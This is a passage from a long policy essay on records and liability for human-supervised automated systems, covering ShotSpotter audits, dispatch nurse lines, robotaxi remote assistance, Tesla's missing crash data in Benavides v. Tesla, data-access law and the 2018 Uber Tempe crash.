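Between 5 and 87 per cent of that month's alerts could have been false, depending on how many of the unconfirmed ones were real. This range is too wide to settle the argument, but even its lower end is ten times the company's 0.5 per cent. June may be an unusually bad month because people set off fireworks before Independence Day. Across the eight months the Comptroller examined, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent. The auditors didn't choose those months at random, and they warn against projecting the results to other periods.

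They also found a flaw in how the contract measures performance. The company has to score at least 90 per cent on this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise the score. In July 2022 the company sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, missed seven shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, which gives a score of 84 per cent. If it had also sent 95 alerts about fireworks, its score would have been 190 ÷ 208, or 91 per cent, enough to meet the 90 per cent accuracy standard that the company says it guarantees New York. The Comptroller chose July 2022 because its score was the lowest of the financial year that began that month, yet it had the highest share of confirmed shootings of the eight months examined.

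The police department replied that later evidence may confirm an alert after officers have left. That is probably true of some alerts, but the department doesn't track such cases. SoundThinking's chief executive and two of its board members argue in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024) that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and ignores fast responses and saved lives. Saving a life could well justify many wasted journeys. But showing that alerts save lives would require following gunshot victims to hospital and comparing those whom police found through an alert with those they found through a 911 call.

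The Comptroller compared response times. In June 2023 police arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after receiving an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Alerts took 43 seconds to reach the police, so measured from the shot, police responding to an alert arrived sooner by 55 seconds plus the time a witness took to call 911. The witness's delay could be several minutes, but no record can show how long it was.

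Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. This may be the most useful number in the audit, because it estimates how many shootings the police would not have heard about without the sensors. Police had to answer about 28 alerts for each one. The total of 122 is less reliable, because the police count a 911 call as one way to confirm an alert. A firework could therefore be counted as a confirmed shooting if a sensor picked it up and two people reported it.

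### Compared with what?

Officers who answer 911 calls about gunshots may also find nothing most of the time, so a confirmation rate of 13 per cent for sensor alerts needs to be compared with the rate for calls. Pittsburgh's City Controller made a comparison of this kind in *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). According to the TribLive reporter Burdelski, about 63 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts were "productive", meaning that responders made an arrest or filed a report, compared with 61 per cent of 911 calls. This test is much easier to meet than the ones used in Chicago and New York, so the 63 per cent doesn't mean that ShotSpotter works better in Pittsburgh. The comparison does suggest that the sensors there were about as reliable as 911 callers. The controller concluded that ShotSpotter improved response times but found no significant fall in crime.

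Other cities still can't compare alerts with 911 calls. In 2025 Duke Law evaluated a pilot in Fayetteville, North Carolina, but had no data on the outcomes of incidents that only 911 callers had reported, or on whether officers had confirmed any gunfire. The evaluation therefore couldn't make the comparison or recommend whether to keep the system.

Comparing alerts with 911 calls can mislead, because sensors can change whether people call. The Chicago report cites a study of St Louis in which 911 calls about gunshots fell by about 30 per cent after the city installed ShotSpotter. If residents stop calling because they expect the sensors to report gunfire, shootings they would once have reported will appear only in the sensor data. The report also cites Brookings Institution research in which only 12.4 per cent of shots fired in Washington led to a 911 call. That research used ShotSpotter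 data to count the shots, so it would have counted false alerts as unreported gunfire.

Cities keep buying gunshot detection even though these questions remain open. On 2 December 2026, Phoenix's council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system called FireFLY. According to Buchanan (2026), *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, an internal police evaluation found that response times had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas with sensors. A police commander said that crime had fallen there too, but conceded that too many other things had changed to credit FireFLY. The article also cites a 2026 review that found no consistent reduction in crime from gunshot detection, though most of the research was on other systems.

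Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now revising its plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. A new pilot could avoid much of the old argument if police fired live rounds into a bullet trap and set off fireworks without telling the company when. Police would then know the source of every test sound, which they almost never do on a real call.

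### The minimum outcome record

An outcome record should make it possible to tell whether the system sent help to the right place. The failures in Seattle, Chicago and New York suggest what it needs:

| Part of the record | Nurse line | Gunshot alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Transferred callers, and those who got an ambulance despite a prompt | Alerts, dismissed sounds, and shootings that police learned of in other ways |
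| One case number | Shared by the dispatcher, nurse, ambulance crew and hospital | Shared by the alert, stop reports and later evidence |
| End point | When care arrived, and any emergency admission or death within 30 days | After 30 days: gunfire, another noise, or unknown |
| Comparison group | Similar calls without a prompt | Gunfire that only 911 callers reported |

Cases where the system decided against sending help quickly most need follow-up, and they are also the easiest to lose track of. An officer who responds to a false alert at least finds no sign of a shooting. When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a gunshot, no officer goes to look unless someone else reports it. If a dispatcher wrongly transfers a caller, the caller will often still get an ambulance later, but the mistake stays hidden unless someone links the ambulance trip to the original call.

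Follow-up has to last long enough to record the harm. A 24-hour limit suits a rule for urgent reports, but it would probably have missed the death of Hogan, who may have lived two more days. The record also needs separate entries for "no" and "unknown". CONFIRE, a California dispatch agency, does better than Seattle by tabulating what happens to the callers it transfers to nurses. It counted 538 transfers in October 2025, of which 126 ended early. But it put hang-ups, lost connections and newly declared emergencies in one category. An emergency declared during the nurse's call may mean the dispatcher should have sent an ambulance, so it needs its own code.

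A month with no harm is weak evidence about rare harms. If none of *n* callers comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. CONFIRE's other 412 transfers could all have gone well even if the practice seriously harmed one caller in 140. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, an agency would have to follow about 3,000 callers and find no harm. Seattle transfers thousands of callers a year, so it could reach that number fairly quickly.

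Seattle could create a good comparison group by hiding the prompt on a random half of the calls that the software flags, as the Danish and Swedish researchers did with their software's advice. The risk would be low, because without a prompt the dispatcher would decide as dispatchers did before December 2023. Suppose the software flags 2,000 calls. With these invented results, the prompts would have added 160 transfers and three late emergencies:

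| | Prompt hidden | Prompt shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Transfers to the nurse line | 500 | 660 |
| Emergencies that waited over an hour for an ambulance | 5 | 8 |

The evaluators would have to count emergencies among all the flagged callers, including those who weren't transferred. If they compared only the transfers, they would be comparing callers whom dispatchers had chosen for different reasons. A difference between five and eight could easily be due to chance, so the trial would need to run longer.

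This design would measure the harm better than the benefit. The nurse line is supposed to free ambulances for sicker people, and a freed ambulance may go to a caller in either group. To measure that benefit, the city could switch the prompts on and off in alternate weeks and compare how long the most urgent patients waited.

Seattle first needs to know when the ambulances ordered by nurses arrive. AMR sends them, so it presumably has the times. But AMR signed a new five-year contract with the city in September 2025, and Scoggins told Beekman that AMR would have to agree to any change before the contract ends, and that the city hadn't asked for one.

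## Who gets to see the data?

Seattle's dependence on its contractor for data on waiting times is typical, because the company that runs a supervised system holds most of the evidence about it. Outsiders' power to get that evidence varies widely. A regulator can threaten the company's permit and a court can order disclosure, but a legislator cannot compel an answer by writing a letter.

### Seven refusals

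On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked each company 14 questions about its remote assistants, including how often they help, where they work, what licences they hold and how long signals take to reach them. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to say how often assistants step in.

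The companies were more open about staffing. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company uses overseas assistants. Tesla was the only company to tell Markey that its remote staff may drive the car. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* reports that Tesla's staff may take over as a last resort when the car is moving at about 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

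Most of the companies also gave some figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant:

| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | None reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 | None reported |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | None reported |
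| Zoox | None reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given |

Markey's office treats the spread in delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. But the office concedes that nobody has established a dangerous delay for assistants who only answer questions. The round trip for a question and its answer takes about 0.2 seconds longer with Waymo's overseas staff than with its American staff. That matters little if the car is standing still and the assistant needs several seconds to study the picture. It would matter more to someone driving a car remotely, so Tesla's missing figure is the most troubling gap in the table.

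The office also asks whether delay or a missing American licence explains the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. Neither looks likely, because the assistant who gave it was in Michigan. A count of wrong answers by site would be more informative about overseas staff than a licence rule is, but the companies haven't published that count.

The companies could refuse because a single senator cannot compel an answer. A Senate committee can issue a subpoena, but Markey wrote on his own. Refusing brought only some bad publicity, which the seven companies shared.

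### Would the numbers mislead people or help rivals?

Markey's office doesn't give any company's reason for withholding the frequency of assistance requests. According to the office, all seven companies said their cars can drive safely without assistance and would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". A company that believes its cars can drive safely on their own might fear that a high request rate would make them look more dependent on people than they are.

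That fear is partly justified, because a request rate on its own can mislead, as the earlier example of two invented fleets showed. The remedy is to publish the unanswered requests and the wrong answers too. Companies that advertise their crash rates also weaken their own argument that the public can't interpret a rate.

The argument that disclosure helps rivals depends on how detailed the data is. Suppose a company reports 8,000 requests for help per million miles for one quarter. A competitor learns that the company's cars send a request about once every 125 miles, and can roughly estimate its staffing costs. The competitor doesn't learn which scenes the software handles poorly or how the company fixed those problems. That information is in the individual records, and the case for keeping them secret is much stronger. If all seven companies had to publish their rates, each would learn as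 much about every rival as it disclosed about itself.

Trade-secret claims often go further than this. In 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application requested under the state's public records law. The disputed passages included plans for handling emergencies, and a Sacramento judge sided with Waymo. The federal crash-reporting form also lets a company mark its account of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes in 2025, so the public could see that a crash had happened but couldn't read Tesla's account of how it happened. Waymo's accounts were public.

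A rival seems to gain little from two sentences about a car that reversed into a post. A company might have a good reason to hide a detail, such as the name of an unreleased sensor, but it can black out the name. The Cruise case is a strong argument against hiding the whole account, because Cruise left out what the car did after the first impact, and other people at the scene could have contradicted its account.

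### What California can demand

The California DMV has stronger powers than Markey. Under the rules it adopted in April 2026, it can send a manufacturer a Preliminary Information Notice or a Request for Information about an incident. It can ask for video, the time and place, the software version, the contributing factors and what the company did to prevent a repeat. If the company doesn't respond or gives misleading information, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

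A credible report from the public, or on a publicly accessible platform, is enough to justify a notice. This matters because the DMV used to learn of stranded robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. The department can also ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, so one video of a car passing a school bus could lead to a list of all such cases in California, including what an assistant answered in each.

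It is less clear that the DMV could use these powers to ask how many questions assistants answer in an ordinary month. Both kinds of request concern incidents, and a correctly answered question isn't one. Without that total, the department could count the wrong answers but couldn't work out the error rate. The company must make a good-faith effort to reply to a request within a reasonable time, though the DMV can set a shorter limit if it suspects an imminent hazard.

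A company may also have deleted the evidence before anyone asks for it. A manufacturer must keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision for three years. This rule doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, and it doesn't explicitly cover messages between the car and an assistant. Extending it to any event that leads to a police notice or an information request would cost little, but would still miss data the company had already deleted when the notice or request arrived.

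A police officer who stops a driverless car can leave the notice inside it, and the DMV then relies on the manufacturer to forward it. The Assembly points out that the officer has no clear way to check that the manufacturer has done so. The DMV could fix this by requiring officers to send it a copy, as it already does when they issue a notice without stopping the car.

The California DMV may consult outside experts, but the rules provide for this only when it reviews a safety case, the company's argument that its vehicles are safe enough for a permit. The company submits a description of the safety case and its evidence instead of all the evidence, which the DMV says may be "highly technical and voluminous". An expert who reads only the description will struggle to spot a wrong number, though they can still spot a bad argument. The department can ask for more information, but how much this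 helps depends largely on whether its experts know what to ask for.

In California, a company that collects passengers' personal information that the car doesn't need for safe driving must either tell them or make the information anonymous. The state's public records law separately lets the DMV withhold trade secrets, so when a company marks its federal crash report as confidential, the DMV still gets the full text, but the public may not. This is a reasonable compromise only if the DMV has enough staff to check the reports and publishes its own conclusions, because the public may be unable to check the company's account.

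EU authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems under the AI Act. They can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and can demand source code if other ways of checking the system have failed. They too must protect trade secrets.

### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

An injured person can ask a court to order disclosure, but must first know what to ask for. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to know this, even with good lawyers.

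On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light where the road ended at a T-junction, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Accounts of its speed range from 62 to 70 miles per hour. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Fortune (2025), the couple had been stargazing.

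Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcripts that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data that included what its cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had been transmitting data at the time.

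Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued a year later. In May 2023 their lawyers asked for the crash data and for the video that Tesla can make from a snapshot to show what the car perceived. Tesla produced camera footage and some logs, but said it had no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the company had searched its index for the identification numbers of the computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. Two court hearings in 2024 did not produce one either.

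In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got both computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs had hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who objected that this could install updates and destroy the evidence. That October he examined a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the key data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

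The hacker's video showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through them. Tesla's lawyer argued that this gave an attentive driver time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it meant the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. At 65 miles per hour, 170 feet is about 1.8 seconds. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's logs would let them show that the car's radar had detected the parked car from more than 350 feet, or about 3.7 seconds. A distracted driver is much more likely to brake with 3.7 seconds' warning than with 1.8, so the missing data mattered a great deal in judging what the car could have done.

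Nobody has proved that Tesla hid the snapshot. Electrek calls it a cover-up, and a Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy. But Judge Beth Bloom, who saw much of the evidence before the trial, was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld or destroyed anything on purpose. In April 2025 she found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of searching for the data. She refused to rule for the plaintiffs without a trial, partly because they had everything they had asked for three months before the trial began.

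Her ruling is fair to Tesla on the evidence, but it shows how weak the incentive to search properly is. If the hacker had failed, the plaintiffs couldn't have shown that the data existed, and Tesla would probably have faced no penalty for its bad search. Because he succeeded, their case suffered little harm and the penalty was small. In a separate Florida death case, a judge did find that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over test records. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company produced 123,000 pages four days before the hearing on the matter, in July 2025.

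In August 2025 the Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the jury punished Tesla for the missing data far more heavily than the judge did.

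Bloom has since upheld the verdict and refused a new trial, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) stresses that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the jury mainly blamed the driver. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would still leave about $129 million. The U.S.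 Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The plaintiffs got the data because the police had kept the hardware and someone knew how to read it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't do the same after a crash today, because Tesla has tightened access. The family in call 617 would have even less evidence, because there is no wreck to take to an expert and the only copies of the software's input and output may be on the provider's server.

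### Workers and patients who ask for their own records

In the EU and the UK, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to get a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds on them without suing, normally within a month and free of charge. A platform driver can use it to get trip records, ratings and fraud flags. The right to a copy applies even when a person reviewed the decision. The Amsterdam ruling that denied one Uber driver an explanation, because a person had really intervened, concerned a different part of Article 15.

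Companies often answer that how their software works is a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. That is better than letting the company decide, but a driver who has just lost their income may not be able to wait that long.

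A driver's own file also can't show whether the software treats other drivers better. Drivers can pool their copies for a union or foundation to analyse, but the volunteers may not be typical, because drivers with a grievance are more likely to join. A fair comparison requires figures for all drivers, which the regulator or the platform has to provide.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A courier who wants evidence for a dismissal claim might then have to argue about motive before getting the data. The Court of Justice has so far taken the opposite view, holding in 2023 that a patient who wanted dental records for a possible malpractice claim didn't have to give a reason.

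Article 15 covers supervisors too. The dispatcher in call 617 could ask for records of their own response times and overrides, and would need those records if the service blamed them for the death. The remote assistant in Michigan has no equivalent general right under US federal law, and would need the employer to share the records or a lawsuit to obtain them.

The woman in call 617 could have asked for the recording and her risk score if she had lived. The GDPR doesn't cover data about the dead, so her husband could ask only for data about himself, such as his own side of the call. In England, a 1990 law gives people with a claim arising from a patient's death access to the patient's health records. But it covers only records made by or for a health professional, and the ambulance service could argue that a dispatch log isn't one. Legislators should make clear that the law covers dispatch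 logs, because patients can't request the data themselves in the cases where the software did the most harm.

### Contracts that lock out the deployer

The ambulance service may be unable to answer the husband even if it wants to. It has the phone recording and a record of the dispatcher's click. The software firm may have the transcript with its timestamps, the risk score and the version number. If the contract gives the service no right to read those records, it can't find out what went wrong. It might not even know that it should report a serious incident.

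The AI Act only partly solves this. Deployers will have to keep only the logs under their control, so if a contract leaves every log with the provider, the deployer has none to keep. Providers must explain in their instructions, where relevant, how a deployer can collect and interpret the logs. That helps the deployer read the logs it has, but doesn't clearly entitle it to the rest.

Another EU law, the Data Act, gives owners and renters of connected products a right to the data their use generates, and lets the manufacturer refuse to protect trade secrets only in exceptional cases. After a crash, a Tesla owner in Germany could use this right to request the car's data, but a pedestrian hit by the car could not. An ambulance service that subscribes to dispatch software probably has no connected product to base a claim on.

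A deployer has most bargaining power before it signs. A public service could require four things:

- read access to every log entry about its own calls, including inputs, outputs and software versions
- a copy in a format that it can open without the provider's software
- permission to show the records to regulators, courts and the people they concern
- access for as long as someone can sue, even if the contract has ended

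The provider may object that a customer with every input and output could train a copy of the model. This is possible for a service that takes 1,000 calls a day, since it would collect 365,000 examples a year, but the contract can forbid it, and the customer has a much better reason to need the records. A small ambulance service may not be able to win these terms alone, so it would make sense for a national health service to negotiate them for everyone.

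### Arrangements that could work

**Standard formats** make records from different companies comparable. California already requires manufacturers to report crashes, stranded cars and mileage in its own spreadsheet templates. It could add one for requests to remote assistants, with columns for unanswered requests and wrong answers. But a template fixes its definitions in advance. One built around overrides would have no place for the Austin answer, and if the template changed later, new records couldn't be compared directly with those from earlier years. Small services would also have to pay to adapt old software.

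**Tiered access** gives each group the detail it needs. For a dispatch service, the tiers might be:

| Who | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and accident investigators | Everything, including recordings and software versions | On demand |
| The deployer | Every record from its own service | At once |
| The patient, their family or the dispatcher | The full record of their own case | Within a month |
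| Approved researchers | A random sample of cases without names | After a review |
| The public | Counts and rates | Every quarter |

The EU already does something like this for social media, where approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms. But someone has to approve the researchers and settle arguments about who belongs in which tier. Removing names also doesn't always protect patients' privacy, because in a village with one cardiac arrest a year, the date of the call is enough to identify the patient.

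**An independent custodian** would hold records that neither side in a dispute could lose or edit. NASA already does something similar with pilots' reports. A custodian with full copies would need money, some protection from the companies that might fund it, and good security, because the copies would attract thieves.

A cheaper version would store only a receipt for each record, with the time, the case number and a fingerprint of the contents. A receipt can't replace lost data. But if a receipt had shown that Tesla received a snapshot from McGee's car at about 9.17 that evening, the company could hardly have concluded from a failed search that the car never sent it, and the plaintiffs wouldn't have needed the hacker to prove that it did.

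**Delayed publication** addresses much of the concern about rivals, because details of last year's software are worth less to a competitor than details of this month's. It also gives the company time to check its figures. But the public learns about hazards late. With a one-year delay, parents in Austin would not have read about the illegal passes of school buses until the next school year. The delay should therefore cover routine case records but not hazards the company has reported to a regulator or issued a recall to fix.

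## Who is liable when the person followed the machine?

A complete log of call 617 would show that a dispatcher with six calls waiting accepted a bad recommendation after 4.1 seconds, but not who should pay for the result. In most legal systems an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work, so the woman's husband would normally claim against the ambulance service, and the dispatcher would pay nothing. The dispatcher could still lose their job or, in an extreme case, face prosecution. The ambulance service might try to recover its money from the software firm, but the firm's contract may well require a trained person to check every recommendation. Courts rarely decide these disputes because the parties often settle, as Seattle's ambulance contractor did after Pamela Hogan's death.

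A sensible way to start is to ask who could have prevented the harm. The answer depends on what the supervisor did:

| The supervisor | Supervisor could have | Deployer could have | Provider could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a bad recommendation | Checked it against the caller's own words | Made disagreeing as easy as agreeing, and hired enough staff | Fixed the error, or shown that the data was old |
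| Overrode a good one | Asked a colleague | Told staff how their earlier overrides turned out | Cut the false alarms that taught staff to ignore it |
| Failed to answer | Answered, or passed the question on | Sent unanswered questions to someone else | Chosen a safe default for silence |
| Had no real chance to act | Almost nothing | Refused to count the person as a safeguard | Warned earlier, or made the system act by itself |

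When a supervisor accepts a bad recommendation, all three parties have usually contributed. In call 617, the dispatcher could have opened the live audio, the service set the 30 per cent threshold, and the firm's software was working from an old transcript.

When a supervisor overrides a correct recommendation, the software's earlier false alarms may be partly to blame. Fewer than one in five of the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software suspected were real, so a dispatcher who ignored a correct alert there may have learned to do so from the incorrect ones. Even so, the override looks like the supervisor's mistake alone, and a claim that the software was defective would probably fail because its recommendation was right.

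If the supervisor never answers, the system's next action matters most. When a dispatch program treats four seconds of silence as approval, its designers decided months earlier that it would proceed. Making a person liable when they had 0.2 seconds to act does not improve safety, because no amount of care would have helped.

Supervisors often face blame whichever way they decide. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. Critics accuse them of ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

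### The death in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is hard to place in the table because the safety driver had almost no time to act after the car's warning but plenty of time before it. At 9.58 pm on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

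The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why the car's early detection of Herzberg didn't prevent the crash. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would keep walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

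The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and it didn't alert the driver during that second. After the wait, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

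The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

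Her account changed. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no input at that time. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said that while the show was playing, she was looking at the messaging app Uber's employees used. The phone was out of the cabin camera's view, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what she was looking at. If the lawyers were right, her employer's messages helped to distract her.

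The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency had contributed, along with Herzberg's own crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had several chances to prevent the death:

| Precaution | What Uber did | Evidence that it mattered |
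|---|---|---|
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched it off in self-driving mode | In Volvo's simulations it avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed below 10 mph in the rest |
| Software that expects people to cross anywhere | Added it after the crash | In Uber's simulation, the later version braked more than four seconds before the original impact |
| A second person in the car | Removed about five months earlier | A colleague could have seen Herzberg, or told Vasquez to look up |
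| Reviewing the cabin video | Rarely did so | Reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule |

Uber switched off the Volvo's braking because the car's radar and Uber's own radar interfered with each other. But when it resumed testing nine months later, it had solved the problem by changing the frequency of its radar. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

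Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on the company to Yavapai County (Yavapai County Attorney's Office, 2019), which found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

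### Was she a "moral crumple zone"?

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

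Htin thinks Vasquez fits this description. He argues that people who have to watch a reliable machine lose focus and look for stimulation, so prosecutors punished her for a predictable human weakness. The timing doesn't support this very well, because the show began playing at 9.16, before the car reached a public road, so that evening's monitoring hadn't worn her down. But she had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times, and after a long run of uneventful trips she may have come to believe that nobody needed to watch. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

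She also had more control than the theory assumes. She could steer and brake, the road was lit, and she had a clear view. A driver who had been watching the road and still failed to react within 0.2 seconds of the alert would fit the theory much better.

The distribution of blame fits the theory better. Vasquez controlled one of the precautions that could have saved Herzberg, and Uber controlled all those in the table. Uber's were also more dependable, because emergency braking doesn't rely on a person staying attentive. Yet Vasquez got a criminal record, while Uber reached a private settlement. Vasquez was rightly held responsible for her own part, so the crumple zone lies in Uber not facing similar consequences for its part. Her phone use is easier to explain to a jury than the one-second delay in braking.

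### How much care is reasonable?

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and the best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case about an absent supervisor. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) he reasoned that the answer depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of harm without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). The owner is negligent for skipping the precaution if

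*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a dispatcher accepts a software error on 1.2 per cent of calls, as in the example of 1,000 calls, and that 1 per cent of those errors cause a loss of $1 million. The expected loss per call is 0.012 × 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $120. If a $5 check would halve the number of accepted errors, it would save $60 a call, and a service that skipped it would be negligent. The right comparison is with the $60 that the check saves and not with the whole $120, which matters when the service considers further checks:

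| Precaution added | Cost per call | Expected loss falls | Saving | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher reads a fresh transcript | $5 | $120 to $60 | $60 | Yes |
| Second dispatcher listens in | $20 | $60 to $30 | $30 | Yes |
| Third dispatcher listens in | $20 | $30 to $15 | $15 | No |

Whether the $5 check is worth its cost depends on how often accepted errors cause a large loss, which few services know. The check breaks even at one $1 million loss in every 100,000 calls. To show that the true rate is lower, a service would have to follow about 300,000 callers and find no such loss, which would take ten months at 1,000 calls a day. Htin suggests that a central database of failures and near misses could supply this rate. Once a failure had appeared there often enough, no company could call it unforeseeable. Insurers could help too, since they see claims from many companies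 and can charge more to those that skip a cheap precaution.

The formula counts a dollar the service saves as equal to a dollar the caller loses, although the service chose the risk and the caller didn't. It also requires someone to put a price on a life, and if courts base that price on lost earnings, the formula will justify less care for pensioners. Any harm the check itself causes, such as delaying every call by 30 seconds or leading dispatchers to reverse more good recommendations, belongs in *B* and could easily outweigh the $5.

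The formula also leaves open who should take the precaution. Suppose the software firm could fix the old-transcript problem once, for $100,000, and 100 services each use the software on 365,000 calls a year. Spread over one year's calls, the fix costs about a quarter of a cent per call, compared with $5 for a human check. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, which here is the firm.

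Htin sees a further problem when the software detects patterns that people can't. A doctor can't confirm by looking a tumour that is invisible to the human eye, so the burden of checking is effectively infinite and the formula seems to excuse everyone. But the hospital could still order another test, and a court should consider that precaution instead. The problem rarely arises in dispatch, because callers usually report things that anyone can understand, such as a wife's aching jaw.

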